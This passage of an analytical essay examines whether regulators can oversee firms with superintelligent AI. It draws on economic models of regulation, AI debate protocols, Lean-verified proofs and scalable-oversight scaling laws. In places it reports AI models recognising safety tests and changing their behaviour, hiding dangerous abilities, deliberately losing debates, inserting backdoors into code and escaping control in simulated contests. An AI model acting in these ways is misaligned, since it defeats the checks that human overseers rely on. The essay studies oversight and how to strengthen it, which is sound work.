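These models also depend on the regulator knowing which costs are possible for the firm and how likely each one is, even though it does not know the firm's actual cost. Armstrong and Sappington acknowledge that they assume a regulator well informed about "the precise manner in which his knowledge of the environment is limited". The models therefore describe an information gap, in which the regulator lacks one number and knows which one, rather than an expertise gap, in which it may not know what to ask.

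### Cheaper production and hidden harm

Suppose the firm in the first example acquires a superintelligent AI, which secretly cuts the low cost of the water main from 20 to 5. The regulator doesn't notice and still offers 60, so the public still gains 60. If the regulator knew the firm's cost, the public would gain 115 when the cost is low and 60 when it is high, an average of 87.5. The cost of ignorance has therefore risen from 20 to 27.5, and a low-cost firm's rent from 40 to 55.

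The public is no worse off than it was before the AI arrived, but it has missed its share of a new gain. Telling the regulator that such an AI exists would not help much, because an offer of 5 would bring in only 57.5 on average, and 60 would remain the better offer. If the AI also made low costs far more common, a regulator that did not realise this would overpay more often, but never by more than the 60 it pays, however large the firm's advantage.

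If the regulator knows what it is buying and only the firm's costs are hidden, a widening knowledge gap does not necessarily mean a growing loss. This weakens the argument about superintelligence in one respect.

The result changes if the cheap method also does harm that the regulator cannot see. Suppose the AI's new pipe lining slowly releases a compound into the water, causing damage worth 150. The regulator offers 60. Half the time, the firm uses the expensive method and the public gains 60. The other half, the public gains 60 but suffers 150 in damage, a net loss of 90. The average is −15. If the damage were 1,500, the average would be −690. The price limits how much money the firm can extract because the regulator doesn't know its costs, but no term of the contract limits the unseen harm to people who drink the water.

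| | Regulator offers 60 | Regulator offers the low cost | Regulator knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost is 20 | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| AI cuts the low cost to 5 | 60 | 57.5 | 87.5 |
| The cheap method also does harm of 150 | −15 | −17.5 | 30 |

The last figure in the table is 30 because an informed regulator would reject the cheap method and pay only for the expensive one, which is available half the time.

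The regulator cannot set a price that attracts only safe firms, because any payment that covers the safe, expensive method more than covers the harmful, cheap one. Cutting the offer to 5 makes things worse, because it then attracts only harmful firms. Baron and Myerson's more elaborate terms would have the same weakness, because they sort firms by cost and pay a rent to those with the lowest costs.

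A regulator that suspected the harm but could not tell the two methods apart could refuse to build at all. It would then get 0, which is 30 less than it would get with full knowledge but better than −15. Refusing limits a loss that could otherwise be unlimited. Whether the regulator should refuse depends on how likely the harm is. If it puts the chance that the cheap method does damage of 150 at *s*, an offer of 60 brings in 60 − 75*s* on average, so it should go ahead unless *s* is above 80 per cent. With damage of 1,500, it should refuse once *s* is above 8 per cent. To apply either rule, the regulator must first think of the harm and roughly estimate its size, and an expertise gap can prevent both.

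The arithmetic does not imply that cheap methods are harmful. An AI could equally find a method that is both cheaper and safer, and a firm that would suffer from the harm has a reason to ask for one. The danger is greatest when the AI searches for the cheapest method that will pass a fixed set of checks, as in the earlier solvent example. PFOA was a real harm of this kind, and the EPA's difficulty with it did not come from secrecy about DuPont's production costs.

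### A limit on the worst case

AI could change an industry so quickly that nobody could sensibly estimate how likely each possible level of a firm's costs was. Guo and Shmaya (2025), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, ask what a regulator can achieve without such estimates. The firm in their model knows its own costs and exactly how much consumers would buy at every price. The regulator knows only a ceiling on what any consumer would pay for a unit. It judges each policy by its *regret*, the difference between what the regulator would have achieved with full knowledge and what it does achieve. It picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

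When the regulator cares only about consumers, the best policy is to cap the price at half the most that any consumer might pay. Suppose that no patient values a treatment at more than $1,000, and that the regulator caps the price at *k* dollars. If every patient values the treatment at $1,000 and it costs nothing to supply, an informed regulator would have secured the whole $1,000 for each patient. Under the cap, the firm charges *k*, so the regret is *k* per patient. If the firm must instead first spend *k* per patient on a factory, it gains nothing by producing. If it stays out, patients miss a treatment worth $1,000 − *k* more than it costs, and that difference is the regret. A higher cap increases the first regret and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at a cap of $500.

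Guo and Shmaya prove that a cap of $500 keeps the regulator's regret at or below $500 per potential patient, whatever the firm's costs and demand, and that no other policy guarantees a lower maximum. If the regulator gives profit some weight α, it limits the firm's revenue per unit to the ceiling divided by 2 − α, adds a subsidy for each unit sold below that level, and caps the total subsidy. By their formulas, the maximum regret per potential patient is about $333 if a dollar of profit counts for half as much as a dollar for consumers, and about $206 if the two count equally.

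This guarantee is unusually relevant to superintelligence because the firm in the model already always finds the most profitable response to any policy. An AI could make a real firm behave more like the one in the model, but could not make it cleverer than the model allows for.

An AI could still help the firm get around the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the regulator observes both the price and the quantity sold, and that it commits to a policy before the firm chooses them. The firm might keep to the cap but add fees that the regulator does not recognise as part of the price. It might also quietly make the product worse, since the model does not include quality.

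In the basic model, the firm also charges everyone the same price, whereas an AI might work out what each customer would pay and charge exactly that. Guo and Shmaya point out that their analysis covers this case too. Such a firm's revenue equals the full value of its product to its customers, so the regulator can learn that value from the firm's sales figures. A regulator that cared only about consumers would then let the firm keep half.

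The ceiling may be harder to establish. Regulators can reasonably guess the most anyone would pay for a litre of water, but not for a type of product that an AI invented last month. The guarantee is also proportional to the ceiling, so it can still allow enormous losses. If some patients would pay $1 million for a treatment, the worst case is a loss of $500,000 per potential patient.

The model also leaves out harm to third parties. It includes only what buyers gain, what they pay and what the firm earns. If each unit did unseen damage to bystanders, the regret could rise by the full amount of that damage whenever the firm sold anything, and a price cap would not prevent this. A ban would limit the regret to the value of the forgone product, at most $1,000 per potential patient in the example, just as refusing the water main limited the loss in that case.

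### Advice that the regulator cannot improve on

Regulators must also make technical choices themselves, such as the permitted dose of a drug or the conditions of a licence, and the firm often knows more about the effects of each choice. Its advice is useful but biased. Economists usually analyse this situation with a model that Crawford and Sobel published in 1982, in which the expert knows exactly one thing that the decision-maker does not.

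In that model, a firm that honestly recommends the setting it prefers also reveals which setting is best for the public. Suppose the regulator knows that the firm always prefers a setting one notch below the public's best. If the firm recommends 7, the regulator infers that 8 is best for the public and chooses 8. A firm that expects this will keep its advice vague, and both sides lose some of the benefit of the firm's knowledge.

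Callander (2008), in *A Theory of Policy Expertise*, objects that this oversimplifies expertise, because a single recommendation can turn a layperson into an expert. In his model, one recommendation reveals only part of what the expert knows. He uses it to explain why legislatures hand some decisions to government agencies, and it predicts they can do so only when the issue is complex enough.

*Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) extends this idea and gives a small example. In regulatory terms, suppose the firm recommends setting 7, which leaves the outcome one unit from what the regulator wants. The regulator knows that either 8 or 9 would give it exactly what it wants, but not which, and that every setting other than 7 and the right one would leave the outcome 100 units off. Its loss is the square of the distance. If it accepts 7, it loses 1. If it guesses between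 8 and 9, and the two are equally likely to be right, it loses either 0 or 10,000, an average of 5,000. It therefore accepts 7, even though it is certain that a better setting exists and that the firm is steering it away from it.

The main model has a continuous range of actions, and each action *a* leads to an outcome ψ(*a*). The regulator's utility is −ψ(*a*)² and the firm's is −(ψ(*a*) − *b*)², so the regulator wants the outcome to be 0 and the firm wants it to be *b*, which measures how far their aims differ. The regulator knows the outcome of the existing policy. It also knows that each step away from that policy lowers the outcome by |μ| on average and adds σ² to its variance. The outcomes follow a path called a Brownian motion with drift. The firm knows the whole path and recommends the first action that produces exactly *b*.

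The regulator could use this advice as a starting point and go a further distance *d*. On average that would bring the outcome closer to 0, but the regulator would be less sure of where it would land. Its expected loss would be

(*b* − |μ|*d*)² + σ²*d*

For a very small step, the improvement raises the regulator's payoff by about 2*b*|μ|*d*, and the added risk lowers it by σ²*d*. If the range of actions is unlimited, the regulator therefore does best to accept the recommendation unchanged whenever *b* is no larger than σ²/(2|μ|). The firm then gets exactly the outcome it would have chosen if it had made the decision itself, and the regulator loses *b*².

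Suppose the existing policy has an outcome of 2, |μ| and σ² both equal 1, and *b* is 0.4. The regulator follows the firm's advice and loses 0.16. Without that advice, its best choice would be to move 1.5 steps, with an expected loss of 1.75. If σ² rises to 100, the effects of untried actions become far harder for an outsider to predict. A regulator acting alone would then keep the existing policy rather than experiment, and would lose 4. With the firm's advice it would still lose 0.16, because its loss is the square of *b*, the difference in aims, and does not depend on the size of the knowledge gap.

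A wider knowledge gap lets the firm get its way despite a larger difference in aims. If *b* is 1 and σ² is 1, the regulator would rather go further than the firm recommends, and the firm may not get its way. If σ² is 100, the same firm gets exactly what it wants. An AI that made a firm's field much harder for outsiders to follow could therefore do the public considerable harm, because the regulator would then accept a bias that it would once have corrected. The harm is limited because the regulator would not follow advice that it knew would leave it worse off than keeping the existing policy.

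A limited list of actions can strengthen the firm further. If nothing on the list produces *b*, the firm recommends the action that comes closest, which is also the best one available for the regulator. The regulator cannot tell whether any action on the list produces *b*, so if it overrides the advice, it may be rejecting the option that both sides prefer. Aybas and Callander show that with a short enough list, the firm can get its way even when *b* is above σ²/(2|μ|), though the outcome is then sometimes worse for both than *b* would have been.

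Learning a little more does not necessarily make the regulator less dependent on the firm. If it discovers that the most extreme action on the list turns out badly, it will expect a step in either direction from the firm's recommendation to make things worse, and it will accept advice from a more biased firm than before. Aybas and Callander also distinguish between practical knowledge of each action's outcome and theoretical knowledge of the process that produces the outcomes. This is close to the difference between an information gap and an expertise gap. A regulator that also lacks theoretical knowledge does not know the values of μ and σ, and is even less inclined to override the firm.

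These results suggest that whose aims the firm's AI serves matters more than how much it knows. If the firm wanted what the public wanted, *b* would be zero, and the regulator would lose nothing by following a vastly better-informed adviser. An AI that obeys the firm gives advice with the firm's *b*, and because the regulator's loss grows with the square of *b*, doubling the difference in aims quadruples the loss.

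The model gives the regulator an important and unrealistic advantage by assuming that it knows *b*. Volkswagen's regulators did not know how far the company would go to sell diesels. Aybas and Callander discuss earlier work by Morgan and Stocken (2003) in which the decision-maker is unsure whether the expert is biased at all. The decision-maker compromises between trusting the expert's recommendation fully and correcting for the bias, and the expert responds with less precise advice. With unlimited actions, the regulator in the main model also knows that the recommended action will produce exactly *b*. It is never surprised by a harm of 150, so the reassuring formula does not apply to hidden harms.

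### Rivals with a reason to speak

A regulator can learn about a firm from other informed parties. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied what happens when several interested parties know the truth and can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result as full disclosure if, whatever the truth is, at least one informed party wants it known. Suppose two companies sell competing pipe linings and both know whether the first company's lining is toxic. The second company will prove it if the lining is toxic, and the first will prove it if the lining is safe. Either way, the regulator learns the truth without running tests or having to trust either company's motives.

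Under premise 4, the regulator gets no AI equivalent to the firm's. It might not need one if a rival had an equivalent AI and a reason to expose what the firm was hiding. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge, relies on a similar conflict of interest.

The number of informed parties matters less than whether their interests conflict. 3M and DuPont both stood to lose if PFOA was dangerous, so having a second informed company did little to help the EPA. An entire industry can have the same shared interest when its members use the same method, and AI companies that train their models in similar ways might all have reason to keep quiet about a common flaw. A rival also has to know about a problem to reveal it. If one company's AI were far ahead of the others, its competitors might be no better than the regulator at noticing a hidden harm.

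The cost of disclosure can also defeat the mechanism. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosing verifiable evidence is expensive, each party may disclose less because others might do it instead. The person who needs the information can then end up worse off when more parties are informed. For example, two rival firms might each wait for the other to pay for a long toxicity study and face the lawsuit that would follow.

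When no rival will speak, a regulator can still put the burden of proof on the firm and treat silence as a bad sign. If a firm could easily prove that its product is safe and does not, the product is probably unsafe. A firm with good evidence will expect this reasoning and show the evidence, so only firms with bad evidence stay silent. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) analyses a version in which the firm investigates in secret and can misreport its findings only to a limited extent. The regulator is as sceptical as possible about every claim, so it learns everything the firm has discovered.

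However, the regulator learns only what the firm has discovered. If managers chose not to ask their AI about a hazard, the regulator could refuse approval until they did. The firm would then have to produce evidence of safety, perhaps a proof thousands of pages long written by its AI. Scepticism and rivalry both work only if the regulator can tell good evidence from bad, which it always can in these models.

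## Checking an answer without being able to produce or follow it

Rost makes the best theoretical case that regulators of superintelligent AI could not tell good evidence from bad, and that losing this ability would weaken several kinds of oversight at once.

### Why separate checks might fail together

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost uses central banks to show how oversight normally works. A central bank publishes its reasoning, its leaders testify before legislators, and politicians can replace those leaders. These checks are largely independent, so a bank that explains itself poorly can still lose its governor over high inflation. But each check needs someone outside the bank who can judge its performance. If legislators and their economists lost that ability, they could not make sense of the published reasoning, tell a good answer from an evasive one, or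 know when to replace the bank's leaders.

Outsiders might be unable to follow an AI's reasoning because they lack the tools to read it, an engineering problem that research could solve. Humans might also be unable to understand the reasoning even with full access to it. Rost expects this second problem with superintelligent AI, because an AI that reasoned only in ways humans could follow would lose much of its advantage.

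This paper is about an AI that itself holds public authority, and not all of his argument applies to a firm that owns an AI. People may be entitled to understand the reasons for a decision that binds them, but a carmaker owes them only a car that meets the limits, whether or not they understand the engine. Some checks on firms also require very little understanding. For example, the Lion Air crash revealed a problem with Boeing's software to people who could not have read the code.

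In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost compares six existing arrangements to look for early signs of the problem. He asks six questions about each, including whether anyone can hold the overseen party to account, whether anyone can correct or stop the AI, and whether the people affected can contest decisions. He rates each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing.

| Arrangement | Ratings of strained or failing, out of six | Main obstacle to oversight | Would disclosure remove it? |
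|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in American courts | 3 | Trade secrets | Yes |
| FDA approval of medical devices that use AI | 1 | Too many devices to review | Partly |
| The EU's AI Act | 3 | Standards bodies decide what legal terms such as "fairness" mean in practice | Partly |
| International nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | 2 | Nobody can count an AI's abilities as inspectors count centrifuges | No |
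| The UK's AI Security Institute | 4 | AI models recognise tests and change their behaviour | No |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 | Companies set the standards and judge themselves | No |

Rost argues that disclosure stops working once the party under oversight can adapt to being examined. A trade secret stays the same when its owner reveals it, but a model that recognises a test could change its behaviour, and Rost cites evidence that advanced models recognise safety tests with nearly 80 per cent accuracy. The problem is not entirely new, since Volkswagen's software also recognised emissions tests. In that case, measurements on the road revealed the cars' real emissions.

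The number of poor ratings tends to rise with the AI's capability, but this trend depends heavily on including the voluntary commitments. Without them and the nuclear inspections, which do not oversee AI, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, and Rost accepts that these would not support even a hypothesis. The weakest institutions also oversee the most capable AI, so ordering the cases by institutional maturity would fit the counts about as well. The comparison therefore illustrates his theory but does not really test it.

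Computer scientists have shown that a weak judge can reliably check some answers from a far stronger party, so a regulator could verify some of a firm's claims without an equivalent AI. Rost thinks that verifying an AI's capabilities does require an inspector as capable as the AI, whereas a nuclear inspector does not need to be as capable as the engineers who built the plant.

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

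A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but if the primes are large enough, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product. If a regulator asked a firm's AI for the two primes, the regulator could check the answer with one multiplication, however much more capable the AI was.

Many answers are harder to check. If the AI reports how many primes there are below some enormous number, for example, checking its answer directly could mean testing every number in the range. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI of similar ability dispute the answer, so that a judge needs to check only the point on which the two finally disagree.

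In a small example, there are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose one AI, Alice, falsely claims there are seven, and another, Bob, disputes this.

1. Alice must divide her seven primes between the two halves of the range. She puts four between 0 and 7 and three between 8 and 15. Bob says there are not three between 8 and 15.
2. Alice divides those three, putting one between 8 and 11 and two between 12 and 15. Bob disputes the two.
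3. Alice says that one of them is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob disputes the claim about 14 and 15.
4. Alice must name the prime, and chooses 15. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses.

Alice's figures have to add up at every step, so if her total is false, at least one of its parts must be false too, though she can choose which. If she had told the truth, Bob would have lost whichever part he disputed. The judge only had to add small numbers and test one of them. Even for a range of about 10³⁰ numbers, the debate would take only about 100 steps.

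Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle every question in a class called PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. The judge needs only a reasonable amount of time. ("Reasonable" means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) A judge who checks one AI's answer without a debate can settle only the questions in a class called NP, which most theorists believe is smaller.

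The judge also doesn't need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one AI must name the first mistake and the dispute narrows to a single inference. A judge who doesn't know what a functor or an adjoint is can still see that if there is only one forgetful functor, and it has only one left adjoint, then there is only one such adjoint.

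The theorem depends on demanding conditions. Both AIs must argue perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. In practice they must also be about equally able, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute. The judge must get the last step right, and whether people do must be tested by experiment. Any facts that the AIs reveal must also be genuine. As Irving and colleagues observe, debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

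Under premise 4, the regulator has no AI that could play Bob. A copy of the firm's AI would match Alice exactly, but an obedient copy would lose on purpose if the firm told it to. So the regulator would have to control the copy's instructions, or borrow an AI from a rival firm that would gain from exposing the lie.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob won because he always knew which part of Alice's claim was false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, on physics questions among others. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

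They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A quick test shows it is not prime, so it must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, but the test does not reveal the factor. Suppose Alice claims the number is prime anyway. In a slightly adapted version of the example, she says it has no prime factor below some number X, and none between X and the square root. Bob knows that one of these statements is false but not which. If Alice keeps dividing the range, he has to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row.

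Barnes and Christiano do not think this lie would work. Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is extremely hard, so his failure to find the false step is no evidence that Alice is right. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to distinguish from honest ones. An honest argument can also have many steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin it. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater vouches for and the other suspects has an error somewhere.

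Checking steps at random doesn't help much when a single error can overturn the conclusion. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If the argument is robust enough that its conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, the same 20 checks have at least about an 88 per cent chance of finding an error when the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind.

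Bob loses these debates even though he is as capable as Alice. A regulator with an AI as good as the firm's might therefore fail to expose a false argument, so making premise 4 false would not solve the whole problem.

Later protocols fix part of this problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice must write out her entire argument in steps that a human could check. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Searching the whole argument for the error takes Bob little more work than solving the problem honestly, even if Alice has unlimited computing power.

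Some steps can be matters of human judgement. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must decide which studies have clear flaws. She might predict that three quarters of human raters would find a flaw in a given study. If Bob objects, raters examine that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to her prediction. The number of ratings does not depend on the length of the argument, but the constants in the published proof can still require millions of ratings to settle one dispute.

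This protocol works only if Alice can write such an argument. An extremely capable AI might reach a correct conclusion through reasoning that has no version short enough for humans to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that problem open, and also the question of what happens when human judges are wrong about some steps.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with arguments too long to write out. Alice still divides her claim into parts, but instead of having to find the false one, Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then choose one part and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob would give each of Alice's two statements a probability of about one half. Alice cannot reliably show that either estimate is wrong unless she knows where the factor is, so she now loses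 because nobody can find the error, which previously helped her.

Some honest firms would also lose. If a correct conclusion depends delicately on many uncertain parts, Bob can defeat it by assigning those parts low probabilities. The protocol rejects such arguments, much as the regulator in the earlier example could refuse to build the water main. Bob also needs about as much computing effort as Alice, which a regulator under premise 4 may not have. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

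A regulator might be able to manage without Bob. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally capable AIs, one of which is truthful. They design methods for a judge to question a single AI that it does not trust. One group of methods works when the conclusion would stay the same even if a small share of the underlying facts or judgements were wrong. The AI first commits to its records, so that it cannot alter them to suit the judge's questions, and the judge then checks a sample. In the version that needs the fewest checks, halving the share of errors that the conclusion can tolerate roughly doubles the number of checks, but a longer argument does not require more. No method of this kind can cover every argument, because if a conclusion depends on every fact being right, the judge has to check them all.

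### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge did not publish a paper. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading the code at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

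A proof in Lean consists of steps that apply fixed logical rules to axioms and to results already proved. A program called the kernel checks every step and rejects any that breaks the rules, no matter how intelligent the proof's author is. This check does not require understanding the ideas behind the proof.

The people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

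- Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, some of them by outsiders and in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another check, run on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems depended on. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, also an Anthropic product, but published the scripts so that nobody has to trust Claude or him.

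Understanding the proof took longer. Rubinstein's guide to it, which he wrote with the help of several AIs, was 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. Outsiders could therefore be sure the result was true before they could explain why.

This is a clear exception to the idea that overseers must be as capable as those they oversee. The checkers are ordinary programs, but a more capable AI could not have got a false proof past them unless it had found a bug that they all shared. People still had to judge whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because the kernel could not check that. Otherwise a dishonest author could have proved something much easier and presented it under that name.

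### Which regulatory questions a regulator can check this way

A regulator can use these methods if it can say precisely what the firm must show and can get the relevant facts without relying on the firm's word. Both conditions hold when a firm claims that a proof is valid, because the rules of logic are public and the proof contains everything the checker needs. When a firm claims that it is not misusing its AI, the regulator cannot say precisely what the firm must show and has to rely on the firm's word for relevant facts.

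Misuse has no agreed formal definition. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the managers in the earlier solvent example misused their AI by never asking it about hazards. Debate can work despite some vagueness, because human judges can settle a disputed step, but it cannot supply a standard that the judges have not agreed on.

A narrower rule could be precise enough for a simple program to check. Suppose a law required every instruction to a company's AI to pass through a filter that the regulator had approved. The program could compare the company's log with that rule, even if the log had billions of entries. But the company keeps the log, so the check would miss any instructions it never recorded and any copies of the AI running on machines it never declared. If the company had to commit to its log every evening, it could not rewrite entries later, but it could still leave some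 out before committing.

That is an information gap, and a more capable judge would not close it. Debate and formal proof help with an expertise gap, because they let a regulator assess an argument it could not have produced. The regulator still has to obtain the facts by other means, such as inspection, measurement or testimony.

| Question | Can the regulator state it precisely? | Can it get the facts without trusting the firm? | What could a check establish? |
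|---|---|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | Yes | Yes, the proof contains them | The answer, almost certainly |
| Does this car meet the emissions limit on the road? | Yes | Yes, by measuring | Whether the tested cars comply |
| Can a failed sensor make this flight software push the nose down? | Yes | Partly, if it can confirm which software the aircraft runs | What the software does, but not how pilots respond |
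| Is this pipe lining harmless? | Only for harms that somebody has thought of | Partly, because some harms take years to appear | Whether the lining causes the listed harms |
| Does this AI lack a dangerous ability? | Sometimes | Not reliably, because the AI may hide the ability | That the ability is present, but not that it is absent |
| Is this company misusing its AI? | No | No | A particular misuse, if evidence of it emerges |

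The questions at the bottom of the table are especially difficult because the regulator must establish that something is absent. One genuine email can prove that a company misused its AI, but no collection of emails can prove that it never did. Rost makes the same point about tests of AI models, which can show that a dangerous ability exists but not that it doesn't.

A firm's AI could also exploit precise rules. The AI in the solvent example could prove that a dangerous product passes every required test. The regulator could check that proof without expertise, but it would still need expertise to write a requirement that covers the real danger. An AI that far outperformed the regulator's staff could probably find gaps in the requirement faster than they could close them.

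Regulators can make checking easier by asking narrower questions. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices specify in advance which changes they may make after approval, and any change outside that list may need a new review. Officials then only have to decide whether a change is on the list, which is much easier than reassessing the whole device's safety. Rost considers this the most transferable idea in his comparison, but warns that it would fail with an AI that could game the limits.

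## Experiments in which weaker judges oversee stronger AI

Regulators cannot narrow every question to one that a program or a short list can settle. When they cannot, a judge has to weigh arguments from a party that knows more. The theory of debate assumes that the judge gets the last step right, and experiments can test this. Some early experiments used human debaters, but more recent ones have mostly had weaker AI models or members of the public judge stronger AI models.

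### How the chance of success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest. One AI tries to get something past an overseer, and the overseer tries to stop it. Each side has an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players use. If the overseer's score is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of success is

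*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The overseer's chance of success depends only on the difference between its score and its opponent's. If the scores are equal, it succeeds half the time. It succeeds 24 per cent of the time when it is 200 points behind, about 9 per cent when it is 400 behind, and about 1 per cent when it is 800 behind.

An overseer with a 9 per cent chance of success may get more than one try. If a regulator checked a product 20 times, and each check had an independent 9 per cent chance of revealing a hidden problem, it would find the problem about 85 per cent of the time. Real checks are unlikely to be independent, because a regulator that misses a problem it does not understand will probably miss it again. Engels and colleagues are more concerned with cases in which a single failure is irreversible because a powerful AI escapes control. An overseer with a 90 per cent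 chance of preventing such a failure each year would have less than an even chance of preventing one for seven years. Most regulatory failures are less final. A regulator can, for example, recall a car that it wrongly approved.

The scores in the formula measure skill at one particular contest, which may rise faster or more slowly than general ability. As a rough measure of general ability, Engels and colleagues use scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They propose that skill *s* depends on general ability *g* in three stages:

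- *s* = *s*₁ when *g* is below *g*₁, because the model is too weak to play properly.
- *s* = *s*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂, so each point of general ability adds α points of skill.
- *s* = *s*₂ when *g* is above *g*₂, because more intelligence no longer helps.

They tested this on a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the count to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win from there. The weakest models played badly, and scores rose steadily with model strength until models found the winning strategy. Scores then levelled off, because even a superintelligent AI could not play better than a person who knows that strategy.

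Once a firm's AI reaches this upper plateau, its lead in general ability could grow for ever without making the firm any harder to oversee. Suppose that skill at evading a regulator and skill at catching evasion both rise point for point with general ability, and that both stop rising at 1,500. If a regulator's AI has a general score of 1,400 and a firm's AI has 1,900, the general gap is 500 points, but the gap in the contest is only 100. The regulator then succeeds 36 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent without the plateau. Its chance is still 36 per cent if the firm's AI improves to 3,000, and if the regulator's AI gains 100 points, the two sides are level in the contest.

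But the two plateaus may be at different heights. If the firm's AI levelled off 300 points above the best that any overseer could reach, the gap would be permanent but constant, and the regulator would succeed 15 per cent of the time no matter how much it spent on better AI.

Formal proof is unusually favourable to the overseer, because no amount of intelligence helps anyone get a false proof past a sound checker. No one knows whether a firm's other dealings with its regulator also have a point beyond which more intelligence gives the firm no further advantage. A firm that keeps inventing products also keeps changing what the regulator must oversee, so skill at overseeing last year's products may not carry over.

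### Four contests and a chain of overseers

For their main results, Engels and colleagues had up to 14 models play four contests against one another, in both roles.

| Contest | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five players, identify a sixth who is secretly working against them | 13.5% |
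| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour that another model has added to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but at this gap its judge does barely better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. An overseer acting at random would almost never win the other contests, so even a 10 per cent success rate in them reflects some skill.

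General ability helped the overseer more than its opponent in every contest except Backdoor Code. In debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters' scores stayed flat, as expected when a stronger model argues both sides better. The escaping AI's score in Wargames also stayed nearly flat. That might equally be an upper plateau or a lower one, and if it is the lower one, much stronger models would start to improve. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their attempts produced a working program. Their working attempts were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

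The estimates in the table assume that the overseer may work in stages. A regulator with a weak but trustworthy AI might use it to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next, until the regulator had an AI able to oversee the firm's. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose that skill on both sides rises one point for each point of general ability. The firm's AI is 500 points ahead of the regulator's in general ability but only 300 ahead in the contest, which means the contest would favour the overseer by 200 points if the two were equally able. With *n* equal steps, the overseer's deficit at each step is 500/*n* − 200, and the chain succeeds with probability

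*P*(*n*) = (1 + 10^((500/*n* − 200)/400))^(−*n*)

| Steps | Overseer's deficit at each step | Chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 (a small lead) | 54.8% | 16.4% |

Two steps are best here, but they barely improve on one. A third step makes each check easier and adds another chance to fail.

The value of a chain depends mostly on how far the contest favours the overseer. If it favoured neither side and the firm's AI had a general lead of 500 points, one step would succeed 5.3 per cent of the time and two steps only 3.7 per cent. If it favoured an equally able overseer by 1,200 points, a single step would bridge a general gap of 1,500 points 15 per cent of the time and five steps about 97 per cent. A regulator would therefore gain more from finding a check that an equally capable overseer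 almost never fails than from adding steps to a poor one. It would also need AI systems at every level between its own and the firm's, and under premise 4 nobody provides the most capable of these.

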